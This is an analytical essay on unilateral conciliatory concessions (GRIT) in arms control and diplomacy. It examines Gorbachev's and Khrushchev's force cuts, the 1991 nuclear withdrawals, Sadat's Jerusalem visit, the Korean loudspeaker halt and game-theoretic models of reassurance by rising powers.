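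A government can miss a real concession because its analysts have no professional reason to expect one. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He had just called the rumours of very large cuts "totally unfounded" when a news bulletin reported a cut of 500,000 troops. He said that if his office had predicted this a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". It had struggled to get a hearing even for a prediction of 50,000 to 60,000. He admitted that the agency had never studied whether the Soviet political system might change.

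Military men took the cuts seriously at once. Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called them "the most significant step since NATO was founded". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if Gorbachev carried them out, the threat of a conventional attack without warning would in practice disappear. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan instead called the speech an astounding "statement of surrender". Someone who believes his enemy is surrendering has no reason to trust him more and may well push harder.

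President-elect Bush met Gorbachev and Reagan in New York harbour straight after the speech and said he would need "a little time to review the issues". The advisers he was choosing were more suspicious than Reagan's. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, later wrote that the speech had created optimism "with a largely rhetorical flourish", and he feared that an early summit would let Moscow weaken the West's resolve. Allies had similar worries. On the day of the speech, Italy's defence minister complained to an American envoy that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat", which made it hard to keep up defence spending.

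Scowcroft's position had some basis. If the West had disarmed because of a speech, a hostile Soviet Union could have gained enough to make the deceit worthwhile. But the same suspicion can make every concession look like a threat, and a more dangerous one the more Western voters welcome it. Officials who reason this way need to know what evidence would change their minds.

In a Heritage Foundation briefing written a week after Gorbachev's speech, Jay Kosminsky asked whether the departing soldiers would be combat troops or construction brigades, and whether the tanks would come from the elite divisions in East Germany. He also asked whether those tanks would be modern or old, and whether Moscow would destroy them or just move them further east. He recommended that NATO agree on criteria for measuring the cuts and keep modernising its own forces in the meantime. This was better advice than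 Scowcroft's because it showed Gorbachev's critics what to look for.

### Counting the withdrawals

By October 1989, roughly halfway through the promised period, the Soviets had withdrawn about half of the equipment and units they had pledged to remove from Eastern Europe, according to the National Intelligence Council (1989), which pools the judgements of the American intelligence agencies. The council concluded that the withdrawal was real and would reduce the fighting strength of the remaining forces.

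The council also found changes that Moscow had not fully disclosed. The remaining tank divisions were each gaining an artillery battalion, and artillery battalions were growing from 18 guns to 24. The reorganisation might also require about 2,000 more armoured troop carriers. The council expected a smaller and more modern force, best suited to defence but still able to mount limited attacks. It thought Gorbachev wanted to save money, reduce the West's sense of threat and persuade NATO to relax its efforts, and that he wouldn't risk those aims for a small military advantage that the West would quickly discover.

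People who believed in Gorbachev could cite the withdrawals, while opponents of American defence cuts could cite the extra guns. But anyone who accepted the memorandum could no longer call the cuts empty, so the dispute narrowed to what Gorbachev would do once he had the treaty and the savings he wanted.

Western governments had begun to respond by then, partly out of concern for their own publics. In May 1989 Gorbachev told US Secretary of State James Baker that he would cut some short-range nuclear weapons unilaterally. Washington wanted to modernise its own short-range missiles in West Germany, and the offer made this plan much harder to defend there. Later that month Bush proposed cuts in conventional arms and in American and Soviet troops in Europe, partly to regain the initiative. NATO offered to limit combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss, and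 later gave up the planned new missile. In July 1990 it declared nuclear weapons a last resort. Gorbachev's concessions could therefore lead Western officials to make their own before they were convinced themselves, because they had voters and allies who already were.

### Which steps changed minds

The evidence broadly fits Kydd's account, which he illustrated with Gorbachev's policy of reassurance. The administration gave nothing in return for the moratoria, which a hostile government could also have declared at little risk. The INF Treaty and the withdrawal of tank divisions were more convincing because they removed weapons that a hostile government would have wanted to keep, and other countries could verify their removal. Gorbachev's policy faced a larger test in late 1989, when he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. In his UN speech he had called freedom of choice a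 universal principle with no exceptions. He kept to it even though the Soviet Union lost its whole defensive belt, which no later Soviet leader could easily have recovered.

The bigger sacrifices also came later, however, when Western officials had known Gorbachev longer and had watched his domestic reforms. Nuclear testing shows how much the surrounding trust can matter. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to tests, much like the one Washington had dismissed in 1985. This time Congress passed a law restricting American tests in 1992, and President Clinton then extended the halt. The later Soviet moratorium was no greater a sacrifice than the first, but by then Washington was much less afraid of Moscow and had less use for new warheads.

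Political scientists disagree about how much credit GRIT deserves. In RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT*, Richard Bitzinger asked whether arms control succeeded because of the unilateral steps or in spite of them, and noted that the West had offered little in response. Alan Collins took up the question in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998). Jason Ralph replied in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that GRIT had undoubtedly influenced how the military conflict ended, but that the Cold War was more than a military conflict. He thought Washington held back more because it doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry out his goals than because it doubted the goals themselves.

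Collins (1999), in *Reply*, answered that suspicion of Gorbachev's goals ran deep, especially in the United States. He also argued that the Reagan administration accepted Soviet concessions without reciprocating, believing that its own toughness had produced them. If that is right, it points to a serious weakness in the strategy, because a concession builds trust only if the other side attributes it to the initiator's intentions. A government that attributes it to its own pressure will conclude that pressure works and apply more. The public announcements Osgood recommended were supposed to prevent this, but Gorbachev constantly announced his purposes and many American officials still believed that their pressure had produced the concessions.

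Ralph's point remains important even if Collins is right about the evidence. In Kydd's model a government is either benign or hostile and stays that way, but Gorbachev's colleagues could remove him, as Khrushchev's had. His concessions could leave a successor with fewer tanks, but they could not show what that successor would do.

Gorbachev's concessions also made his removal more likely. Chernyaev had warned him before the speech that thousands of officers would need housing and early pensions, but the government never fully acted on the advice. Senior commanders complained publicly that NATO had not reciprocated enough and would not discuss its navies, where its lead was greatest. Many who thought Gorbachev had given away too much supported the attempted coup of August 1991. Bunn and Holloway suggest that a more equal Western response would have protected him from some of this criticism.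 They still judge that his cuts mattered more in the long term than any other unilateral measure they studied.

### Did economic need force the cuts?

The strongest alternative explanation is that Gorbachev had no choice. The Heritage Foundation's briefing cited estimates that military spending had reached 20 per cent of the Soviet economy, and noted that the country was running short of young men to conscript. Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo support this view. He said the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States, and that publishing the figures would send "our new foreign policy" to hell. After the speech, when colleagues suggested announcing the size of the reductions, he objected that people would learn how large the spending was and the speech would lose its effect.

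Soviet poverty explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military, but it doesn't fully explain how he made the cuts. A poor and hostile government would have tried to trade its cuts for Western ones, as American intelligence expected. If it was too impatient for talks that could last years, it would probably have cut the forces it needed least. Gorbachev instead disbanded tank divisions in the most threatening positions in Europe. He must also have been fairly confident that NATO would not attack, because a country that expects an invasion finds money for its army however poor it is. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) accordingly describes the end of the Cold War as a process of developing trust, and examines why Gorbachev made the choices he did.

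Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff used a record of events between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1989 to test whether Soviet behaviour became more cooperative after Gorbachev took office, after his unilateral initiatives, or after the American build-up of the early 1980s. Gorbachev's accession had the clearest effect, and American pressure seems to have contributed less. The effect of the initiatives did not last, because conflict between the two governments overrode it. These results count against the idea that American toughness was the main cause of Soviet cooperation. They provide little evidence about whether GRIT persuaded Washington, though, because the study was about Soviet behaviour. They also can't separate Gorbachev's influence from that of the economic troubles he inherited, to which a different leader might have responded differently.

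Even when a budget crisis forces a government to cut its army, an adversary can learn a good deal from what it chooses to cut. Suppose trust is one third, so that 100 of 300 possible rival governments are benign, and a budget crisis leads 90 of the benign governments and 120 of the 200 hostile ones to cut their armies. A government that makes cuts is then benign with probability 90 in 210, or 43 per cent, only a little higher than before. But suppose 60 of those 90 benign governments cut the forces they would need for an attack, while only 20 of the 120 hostile ones do. A government that cuts its attacking forces is then benign with probability 60 in 80, or 75 per cent.

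Soon after the speech, an American intelligence estimate recorded that some analysts saw Gorbachev's policy as a search for "breathing space" and thought there was a serious risk that Moscow would become combative again once its economy recovered. Other analysts believed that Gorbachev had fundamentally changed his view of Soviet interests. The first group had a good argument, since a hostile state that expects to grow stronger has every reason to behave well in the meantime. The best safeguard against such a state is a concession that it can't quickly undo. Rebuilding a disbanded tank division takes much longer than ending a test moratorium, so the cuts gave the West some protection even if the first group was right about his motive.

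### The tactical nuclear withdrawals of 1991

By September 1991 the August coup had failed, but the Soviet Union was falling apart, and thousands of its tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons were spread across republics that might soon be independent. On 27 September, three years after the UN speech, President Bush made the first move by announcing that the United States would bring most of its own tactical nuclear weapons home. Gorbachev responded eight days later with a larger withdrawal. The two announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

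| | Bush | Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons to withdraw | Warheads for artillery and short-range missiles, and tactical weapons on ships | All tactical weapons from outlying bases and ships |
| Approximate numbers | Over 3,000 to dismantle and over 1,000 to store | Over 10,000 to withdraw |
| Strategic forces taken off alert | Bombers, and missiles due for elimination under START | Bombers and about 500 intercontinental missiles |
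| Other steps | Cancels several missile programmes | Cancels several missile programmes and returns rail-mobile missiles to their main bases |

The United States kept a few hundred bombs for aircraft in Western Europe. Bunn and Holloway call Bush's action GRIT-like, and Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) also names him as a president who used the approach. Bush invited a response but didn't make his withdrawal depend on one, and he could have sent the weapons back if Gorbachev had done nothing. As commander-in-chief, he didn't need a Senate vote. But unlike Osgood's initiator, he faced an adversary who already wanted to do the same thing. The Soviet Union had begun pulling weapons out of the republics before Bush spoke, and both presidents feared losing track of the weapons. Bunn and Holloway also find it hard to believe that the two sides had not consulted beforehand.

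Gorbachev lost office that December, when the Soviet Union dissolved, but the withdrawal went ahead, moving Soviet tactical weapons to Russia from the former Warsaw Pact countries and the other republics. Few treaties have dealt with as many weapons as quickly as these initiatives did. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Avoiding a Post-INF Missile Race* (2019) credits them with a radical reduction in short-range nuclear weapons.

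It is much less certain whether Russia dismantled all the warheads it had promised to. It is fairly easy to confirm that a base is empty, but a satellite cannot count warheads inside a storage building. The two countries discussed verification, but by early 1998 they had no comprehensive agreement on how to count the dismantled warheads or the nuclear material from them. President Yeltsin offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor a new store for warhead components, but talks on this had also produced no result. Russia was reported at the time to be dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year. Bunn and Holloway warned that the lack of verification might make such measures politically harder to repeat.

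The American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed the 1991 nuclear initiatives among the commitments that Russia was "either rejecting or avoiding". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes this as a reason not to expect Russia to reciprocate if the United States gave up its land-based missiles. Outsiders have no good way to judge the accusation, because the two governments never agreed on how many tactical weapons existed in 1991 or how many remained afterwards.

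The conventional cuts gained a firmer basis in November 1990, when the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that turned many of Gorbachev's unilateral reductions into legal limits with inspections. Negotiators spent most of their time defining the weapons and agreeing how many each side had. The 2018 review also lists this treaty among the obligations Russia was rejecting or avoiding, so the legal limits did not guarantee compliance. But they gave other governments agreed numbers to compare with Russia's actual forces.

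## Failed attempts, other conflicts and statistical studies

Writers who favour GRIT usually argue from Kennedy's nuclear test halt, Gorbachev's force cuts or the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. Bidgood, for instance, bases her case for trying it again with Russia on what Kennedy and George H. W. Bush achieved. These episodes are famous partly because tension fell afterwards. Histories of arms control seldom cover concessions, such as a prisoner release, that a government abandoned after getting no response. The famous cases are therefore evidence that a thaw can follow a unilateral concession, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

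### The selection problem

Studying only successful initiatives can make a tactic seem to help when it makes no difference. Suppose governments have tried 60 unilateral initiatives and their adversaries reciprocated 12 times. The initiators had publicly announced their policy in nine of the 12 successes and 36 of the 48 failures, so one initiative in five succeeded, with or without an announcement. Someone who studied only the successes would conclude that announcements help, because nine of the 12 had one.

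Researchers can also make the strategy's record look better than it is by applying Osgood's rules strictly to failures and loosely to successes. Many writers treat Kennedy's conditional test halt as the strategy's best example, while Alexander George excluded Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium as too conditional.

Bowen's doctoral dissertation, *Getting Your Message Across* (2021), partly corrects this by using largely American archives to compare nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington between 1955 and 1988. By his reading, American officials recognised a sincere signal in five cases and misjudged it in four. These nine are not a random sample either. Bowen included Gorbachev's 1988 cut because other scholars commonly cite it as a success, and several of the nine were negotiated agreements. He also measures whether officials believed a signal, which is a less demanding test than whether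 they reciprocated. Jimmy Carter's officials came to believe the Soviet concessions in the second round of strategic arms talks, but the treaty failed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

Nikita Khrushchev announced four large cuts in the Soviet armed forces without any agreement. The first three came before Osgood published his plan, but they resemble it closely enough to serve as a test. The table draws on Bowen's account.

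| Announced | Promised cut | American response |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 troops | Officials doubt the figures |
| May 1956 | 1.2 million troops | Eisenhower replies by letter and offers no matching step |
| January 1958 | 300,000 troops, including 58,000 from Germany and Hungary | Officials suspect that Moscow is counting earlier cuts again |
| January 1960 | 1.2 million troops, including 250,000 officers | Officials believe the cut but remain suspicious of Soviet aims |

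Khrushchev's figures, which the Swedish colonel Nils Lund set out in 1960, put the first three cuts at 2.14 million troops, more than a third of the 5.8 million in service in 1955. Soviet documents opened since then give an authorised strength of only 4.8 million for 1955. The cuts were real and had begun soon after Stalin's death in 1953, but Khrushchev overstated the original size of the force. Instruments abroad could confirm a test halt but not a troop reduction. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, complained that Moscow had never published detailed figures for its forces, so nobody could work out how large the first cut was.

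Before the 1956 cut, American officials had said troop reductions were the concession Moscow was least likely to make. The Soviet Union's main advantage was the size of its army, and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called military manpower "the hardest nut to crack" in disarmament. When Moscow offered to give up part of that advantage, the same officials found reasons to discount the offer. Eisenhower thought the Soviets were copying his own defence policy, which relied on nuclear weapons so that the army could shrink. Dulles believed the cost of the army and a shortage of farm and factory workers had forced the cut, and that Moscow also hoped to weaken support for West German rearmament. Intelligence analysts expected a smaller Soviet army to fight better on a nuclear battlefield.

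Dulles made a stronger point when he noted that discharged soldiers keep their training. He argued that an army of two and a half million could quickly grow to ten million if enough trained men had weapons to pick up. The West could watch for a tank division being rebuilt, but it had little way to tell whether a demobilised conscript was still a reservist.

Khrushchev had also given Western officials reason to be suspicious. In March 1956 he told the Danish prime minister that Moscow would cut its forces unilaterally, and that it would then be hard to "maintain NATO in front of your public opinion". A month later he told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that a large cut would show the world that the Soviet Union did not want war. He may well have meant both, but an official who had heard only the first remark would reasonably have seen the cut as an attempt to gain an advantage over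 NATO.

The Soviet government tried to explain its cuts, much as Osgood would later advise. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower three times between May and September and said he hoped the cuts would lead to further negotiations. In June the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, told the American air force chief, General Nathan Twining, who was visiting Moscow, that the purpose was to strengthen confidence. Eisenhower answered in August that he doubted such reductions would do much to remove the fear that armaments caused. He wanted aerial inspection, which Moscow refused. Osgood wanted an initiator to persist through trouble elsewhere, but that autumn the Soviet Union caused the trouble itself when its troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. It also made nuclear threats during the Suez crisis.

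The American army shrank in these years, from 1.5 million after the Korean War to 1.1 million in 1955 and 899,000 in 1958. Eisenhower had chosen a smaller army for his own reasons before the first Soviet announcement, so this was not reciprocation, though it could look that way on a graph of the two armies.

The Soviet troop cut of January 1960 came closest to persuading Washington. The month before, Khrushchev (1959), in *Khrushchev Memorandum to CC CPSU Presidium*, had proposed to the party leadership discharging a million or a million and a half men within two years, whatever other countries did. He argued that missiles had made a huge army pointless. He also recognized the security dilemma, writing that the largest army in the world "scares even honest people" in the West who would otherwise welcome disarmament.

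Khrushchev expected to gain even if nobody reciprocated. He thought the cut would release money and labour, raise Soviet prestige and embarrass his opponents. Western countries that kept large armies would drain their budgets, which would make them in a sense an "ally" of communism. A hostile government with enough missiles would have had most of the same reasons to cut troops, so the cut was weak evidence of Soviet intentions. The memorandum therefore fits poorly with Bowen's view that the cuts were a sincere attempt to show defensive aims, although Khrushchev did want to reassure the West as well as beat it.

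Bowen argues that officials believe a concession when the leader who makes it risks his own position at home. In 1956, American officials thought weakness had forced Khrushchev to act. In 1960, he was ending the careers of a quarter of a million officers, and the army resented it so much that he strengthened the party's political control over it. The cut would leave the Soviet Union with about 2.42 million troops, slightly below the 2.5 million that Charles Coolidge, who led a disarmament study for Eisenhower, had just recommended as a minimum for the United States. American officials accepted that the cut was real. But the dispute over Berlin remained unsettled, the growing Soviet missile force worried them, and relations collapsed after the Soviets shot down the U-2 that May.

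According to Real Time 1960s' *tough talk from khrushchev*, Khrushchev suspended the reductions on 8 July 1961 and said that a Western build-up over Berlin had forced him to do so. His own ultimatum had started the Berlin crisis in 1958. If the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* is right, the cuts also contributed to his removal in 1964.

Khrushchev announced his steps, took them without waiting for a promise in return, and kept the means to retaliate. Osgood would have approved of all this. But the West could not easily verify the troop cuts, and Khrushchev did not adjust their size to its response. After Washington ignored a cut of 640,000 troops, he promised one almost twice as large. Osgood would have offered a concession of similar risk in a different field.

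### When the other side prefers the arms race

Better technique might not have helped. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) argues from declassified American documents that Washington did not want the disarmament treaty whose main terms the two sides had nearly settled by May 1955. He calls the situation Deadlock, a game in which a player prefers both sides armed to both disarmed.

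Suppose, on the same scale as the earlier games, that the American government gets 4 if it alone is armed, 3 if both are armed, 2 if both disarm and 1 if it alone disarms. If p is the probability that Moscow disarms, Washington's expected payoff is 1 + p from disarming and 3 + p from arming. Arming is better by two points however much Washington trusts Moscow. Repeating the game doesn't change this. In the prisoner's dilemma both players would gain if they could sustain cooperation, but here Washington would get 2 instead of 3 in every round if both sides disarmed.

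Evangelista concludes that the case counts against GRIT as an explanation of why cooperation fails. Under GRIT, cooperation fails because individual leaders hold mistaken beliefs, whereas he emphasises domestic coalitions that press for more weapons. Horowitz had raised a similar worry about arms workers. But mistrust and unwillingness are harder to separate than the payoffs suggest. Dulles feared that a closed society could secretly rebuild its army after a treaty, and a government that expects such cheating will prefer that both sides stay armed. If this fear produced the American preference, verifiable Soviet concessions could in time have changed it, but if the preference came from service budgets and alliance politics, the concessions would have had to work through American and European voters.

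### Sadat's visit to Jerusalem

The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, took a single step so large that it broke Osgood's first rule. On 9 November 1977 he told his parliament that he was ready to go to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Egypt had fought four wars with Israel, which no Arab state recognised. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, invited him, and he spoke there on 20 November. His concession was to treat Israel, in public and in person, as a state with which Egypt could make peace. He gave up no territory or weapons, and he demanded that Israel leave all the land it had taken in 1967 and accept a Palestinian state.

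Some Israelis suspected a trick, since Egypt had surprised them with an attack in 1973. Days before Sadat's visit, Mordechai Gur, the Israeli chief of staff, warned publicly that Egypt might be preparing another war. But a leader planning war would have had more reason to avoid the visit. Syria, Egypt's main ally in 1973, denounced Sadat at once, and a leader who planned to fight Israel again would need Syria far more than one who planned to make peace. The quarrel with Syria would therefore harm a deceiver more than an honest leader. Kydd's theory requires this difference, and Sadat achieved it without weakening his army.

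Begin first responded with modest proposals, which he brought to Egypt that December and Sadat found inadequate. Talks broke down in January 1978. Thirteen days of American mediation at Camp David in September produced the outline of a treaty. The two countries signed it in March 1979, and Israel completed its withdrawal from the Sinai peninsula in April 1982. The Arab League suspended Egypt, and Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in October 1981.

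Sadat's visit followed Osgood's rules in being public, dramatic and made without a promise of anything in return, but he did not build up to it with smaller unilateral gestures. Egypt and Israel had already tested whether they could trust each other in two negotiated troop withdrawals, in 1974 and 1975, and their envoys had met secretly in Morocco two months before the speech. One bold step can apparently achieve as much as many small ones, at least when the parties have some earlier evidence to go on and a powerful mediator is ready to help. Because the United States also applied pressure and gave aid, it is impossible to say how much the visit itself contributed to the treaty.

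### Loudspeakers on the Korean border

South Korea recently tried a much smaller first step. For decades both Koreas have aimed loudspeakers at each other across the border. The South resumed its broadcasts of news and pop music in June 2024 after the North sent over balloons full of rubbish. A month later the North began playing sounds of howling animals and scraping metal through the night. On 11 June 2025 the South's new president, Lee Jae Myung, stopped the Southern broadcasts without a deal. The noise from the North ended the next day, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *The North vowed to resume its loudspeaker broadcasts* (2026). A South Korean military spokesman quoted in TRT World's *North Korea stops border broadcasts after South halts anti-Pyongyang messages* confirmed that the broadcasts had stopped all along the border.

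The North responded about as quickly as any initiator could want, but it gave up very little. South Korean officials believed that the North made its noise to drown out the South's broadcasts, and so had no reason to continue once they stopped. The South hadn't given up much either. Its military leaders doubted that the broadcasts had much effect, and it had already switched the speakers off in 2004, 2015 and 2018 and on again in 2015, 2016 and 2024. A small sacrifice that the other side values highly is a good way to get a response. But like the test moratoria, it proves little, because either side can reverse it in an afternoon.

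Seoul's later steps achieved less. The Korea Times' *Seoul mulls 'proportionate measure' over Pyongyang's loudspeaker threat* (2026) reports that Seoul took down its roughly 20 fixed loudspeakers in August 2025 but kept more than ten portable ones. Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, said that month that the North had never removed its own. Seoul also proposed military talks to clarify where the border runs, but Pyongyang had not replied by October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea urges NK to stop border escalation acts* (2026). Meanwhile, the North kept laying mines and building barriers. Park notes in *Kim Yo-jong's barrage of words despite vow to act* that Kim Jong-un named the South the "most hostile entity" at a party congress in February 2026.

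The arrangement then came under strain. On 21 September 2026 a mine wounded three South Korean soldiers on their own side of the line. The South Korean military and the United Nations Command blamed the North, which denied it. A month later Kim Yo-jong, angry that the South had fired warning shots when Northern soldiers crossed the line, promised that the North's loudspeakers would be operating by the end of October. The next day she said only that they would be "on standby", and they were still silent at the end of the month, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's loudspeakers remain silent despite Kim Yo-jong's October warning* (2026).

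In August 2015, Seoul responded to a mine blast by turning its loudspeakers back on, the North shelled the border, and the South fired back. In 2026, by contrast, Seoul took its complaint to the UN Security Council and had still not restarted its broadcasts when the October deadline passed. By then the halt had lasted more than sixteen months and had removed one known trigger for escalation. Any restraint by Pyongyang need not reflect trust. Some analysts think it wants the border quiet until it has finished its fortifications there.

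South Korea's government doesn't seem to have given up on small steps. Jooheon Kim (2026), in *Unification minister nominee seeks ‘realistic’ ways to ease North Korea tensions*, reports that Hong Ik-pyo, the nominee for unification minister, promised in November to pursue coexistence through incremental measures rather than high-profile meetings.

### Counting friendly and hostile acts

Statistical studies record every friendly or hostile act between two governments that newspapers report, rather than selecting famous cases. Researchers, or their software, score each event and add up the scores for each week or month. They then estimate how much each government's behaviour depends on what the other did shortly before. Because the record includes uneventful months and rebuffs, it can show whether governments usually respond in kind.

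Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, apply this approach to the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades. They observe that game theorists, psychologists and statistical researchers had all recommended much the same combination of cooperative initiatives and reciprocal responses. The book offers detailed evidence on whether real governments behave as this advice requires, a question critics had raised. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) later used the book's findings to set the conditions for a formal model of relations between Washington and Beijing.

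Some arithmetic shows why it matters how strongly governments reciprocate. Suppose government A makes a friendly move worth 10 points, and each side then returns a fixed share of what it last received.

| Share returned | Total from B | Total from A, including the first 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| One half | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Nine tenths | 47.4 | 52.6 |

When each side returns half of what it receives, B's first answer is worth 5 points and its second only 1.25, so the exchange soon dies out. Tit for tat would not help, because it calls for nothing new once the other side's friendly moves have faded. Osgood's instruction to keep adding new initiatives makes sense in this situation. When each side returns nine tenths, one friendly move can keep relations warm for a long time. But the same arithmetic applies to hostile moves, so two highly responsive governments can also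 prolong a quarrel.

Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, used software to code events between 12 pairs of parties. They found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with a sustained conflict and in most of the others, but reciprocity did not predict whether relations would improve. Where cooperation grew over the long term, the parties had been responding to each other, to the United States or to both, but many responsive pairs remained hostile. GRIT seems to need a responsive adversary, but someone must still make the friendly moves, which may explain why reciprocity alone did not predict improvement. The study begins in 1979, too late to include Sadat's visit.

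Goldstein and others built weekly series of events among the parties to the Bosnian war and found that Serb forces became more cooperative towards the Bosnian government after NATO punished them. Under Osgood's theory, punishment should have made them more hostile. The finding doesn't show how Serb forces would have responded to a concession, but it does suggest that some adversaries yield to pressure, and that a government may choose the wrong policy if it assumes every opponent is mainly frightened.

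Studies of this kind also have weaknesses. A series built from press reports would make the fissile-material cuts of 1964 look more spontaneous than they were, because newspapers did not report the private talks that preceded them. It might also mistake Eisenhower's army reductions for a response to Khrushchev. Most events in such a series are ordinary diplomacy, and a government's usual response to a friendly communiqué is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rival that announced a policy of concessions and kept to it for two years.

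## Concessions by a much stronger party

Osgood wrote his rules for rivals that were about equally vulnerable, like the United States and the Soviet Union, which could each destroy the other for most of the Cold War. The students in the laboratory experiments also had as much to lose as their partners. A much stronger party can safely make larger concessions, but the weaker side may learn less from them about the stronger party's intentions. This problem is worst while the stronger party is still gaining power, because a hostile government then has the most reason to look friendly.

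### What the initiator gets from reciprocation

Waiting for a good response before making a larger concession partly protects the initiator against losses. The response also offsets some of what the initiator gave up and is evidence of the rival's intentions. A much stronger initiator needs this protection least. If A in the earlier five-step example could safely lose 4,000 units instead of 40, it could take all five steps on the same day, regardless of how its rival responded.

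Concessions in return also matter less to the stronger party, since a weak rival has little to offer and the stronger party could take some of it by force. But force can't easily secure willing cooperation, such as that of the people who run a harbour an army has seized.

The rival's intentions matter to the stronger party only to the extent that the rival can hurt it. But a state with a few dozen nuclear weapons may be hopelessly outmatched and still able to start a catastrophic war if it fears for its survival. The stronger party most needs restraint from such a state, which is an unusual form of reciprocation because nobody can see it happen.

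A response can also show whether the weaker side believed the concession. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a government may learn too late that its promises failed to convince, and they recommend regular diplomacy partly to check. But a frightened government may answer warmly even if it doubts the concession, so friendly words from a weak rival are poor evidence of trust.

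The weaker side badly needs to know the stronger party's intentions, and how it responds to concessions affects how much it can learn. Haynes and Yoder (2024) show in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* that when a government reliably rewards friendly acts, hostile rivals have a strong incentive to perform them, so the acts reveal less about a rival's intentions. A government that reciprocates less learns more from friendly acts, but it loses the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states.

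With the payoffs used earlier and trust at one third, a first step needs a stakes ratio of at least 0.67 to deter imitation. If benign rivals cooperated over the main stakes only half the time after a concession, a hostile party would expect half as much from deceit, and a ratio of 0.33 would be enough. Concessions should therefore be easier to judge when the recipient has little to give, since a hostile party has less reason to fake them. But a weak party may give something very valuable by failing to resist while it still can.

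### Who has a reason to reassure

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, sets out when one government (the sender) has reason to reassure another (the receiver). The receiver must be unsure whether the sender's goals are compatible with its own. Those goals must not conflict too badly, because the greediest governments would rather pursue what they want at once. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, such as arming or containing the sender's growth. If it can't, Yoder argues, the sender would do better to exaggerate their differences and demand concessions.

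A completely dominant party has little to gain by pretending to be kind, so if it makes a concession, it probably wants to. Yoder makes a similar argument about declining states. Others have probably already learned what such a state wants from how it behaved at the height of its power, when it was least constrained. He uses this to explain why governments worry more about rising states, but the reasoning should apply to any state at its peak. The state's conduct can still mislead if it has yet to reach its real peak or if it wants to impress someone else.

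While a rising state is weak, stronger states can punish it for hostile acts, so it tends to behave well whatever its intentions. It also has a reason to pretend to be friendly, since a rival that trusts it will let it keep growing. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order. Some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep its economy growing. Washington remained unsure of China's intentions and hedged.

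As China's rise slowed and the two countries' goals seemed less compatible, Beijing stopped playing down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea and began to advertise its willingness to fight for them. Yoder treats this as a move from reassurance to bargaining. The change doesn't prove that the earlier restraint was a pretence, because a benign government might also have taken a harder line as relations worsened.

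Benign rising states can add to the confusion about their intentions by withholding cooperation. In the late nineteenth century, a protectionist United States could leave Britain to maintain an open world economy, whether or not it would support one itself when it grew stronger. It also quarrelled with Britain over Western Hemisphere issues that mattered far more to Washington than to London. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries' remaining goals proved largely compatible. A British official who judged American intentions by the quarrels would have been too pessimistic.

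Concessions on one issue can mislead the other side about a state's intentions on another. Kydd suggested that two states might cooperate over trade first and security later, but Yoder objects that their goals may be compatible on trade and not on security. The objection also applies to Osgood's advice to make concessions in different fields. A stronger party could make generous cultural, scientific and commercial concessions for years without conceding anything on the one matter that the weaker side's safety depends on.

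A stronger party with hostile aims will hide them until the weaker side can no longer obstruct its rise, after which it doesn't need to. The weaker side therefore gets its best evidence of the stronger party's aims when it is least able to act on that evidence.

### When the later stakes grow

Yoder puts no numbers on this problem, but the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes gave their students allow a rough illustration, which is in neither paper. If trust is one third and the stakes ratio is 1, as in an earlier example, a hostile party refuses to concede because it would give up 33 cents now to gain 22 cents later.

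Suppose the conceding party expects to become so much stronger that the later stakes will be worth ten times as much to it. The first step is the same size as before, but its stakes ratio falls to 0.1. The hostile party still gives up 33 cents but now expects to gain $2.22.

| Growth in later stakes | Stakes ratio of the same first step | Hostile party's net gain from imitating | Smallest first step that deters imitation, as a multiple of today's main stakes |
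|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −11 cents | 0.67 |
| Threefold | 0.33 | +33 cents | 2 |
| Tenfold | 0.1 | +$1.89 | 6.7 |
| Hundredfold | 0.01 | +$21.89 | 67 |

A hostile party does better by imitating if it sees more than about a one-in-eighteen chance that the stakes will grow tenfold.

At this level of trust, hostile parties would still imitate only some of the time, so the signal would be weaker but not worthless. In principle, the stronger party could restore the signal's strength by taking a larger first step. A benign party would still be willing to do so, because the largest risk it will accept grows in proportion to the smallest step that deters imitation. But most of what it would have to give up is power it does not have yet, such as weapons that nobody has invented, and it can't give those up unless it finds some way to bind its future decisions.

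Yoder accepts that rising powers can sometimes reassure other states. He points to formal models in which their signals remain informative enough to prevent all-out preventive war between compatible states, though large power shifts often leave those states in costly competition short of war.

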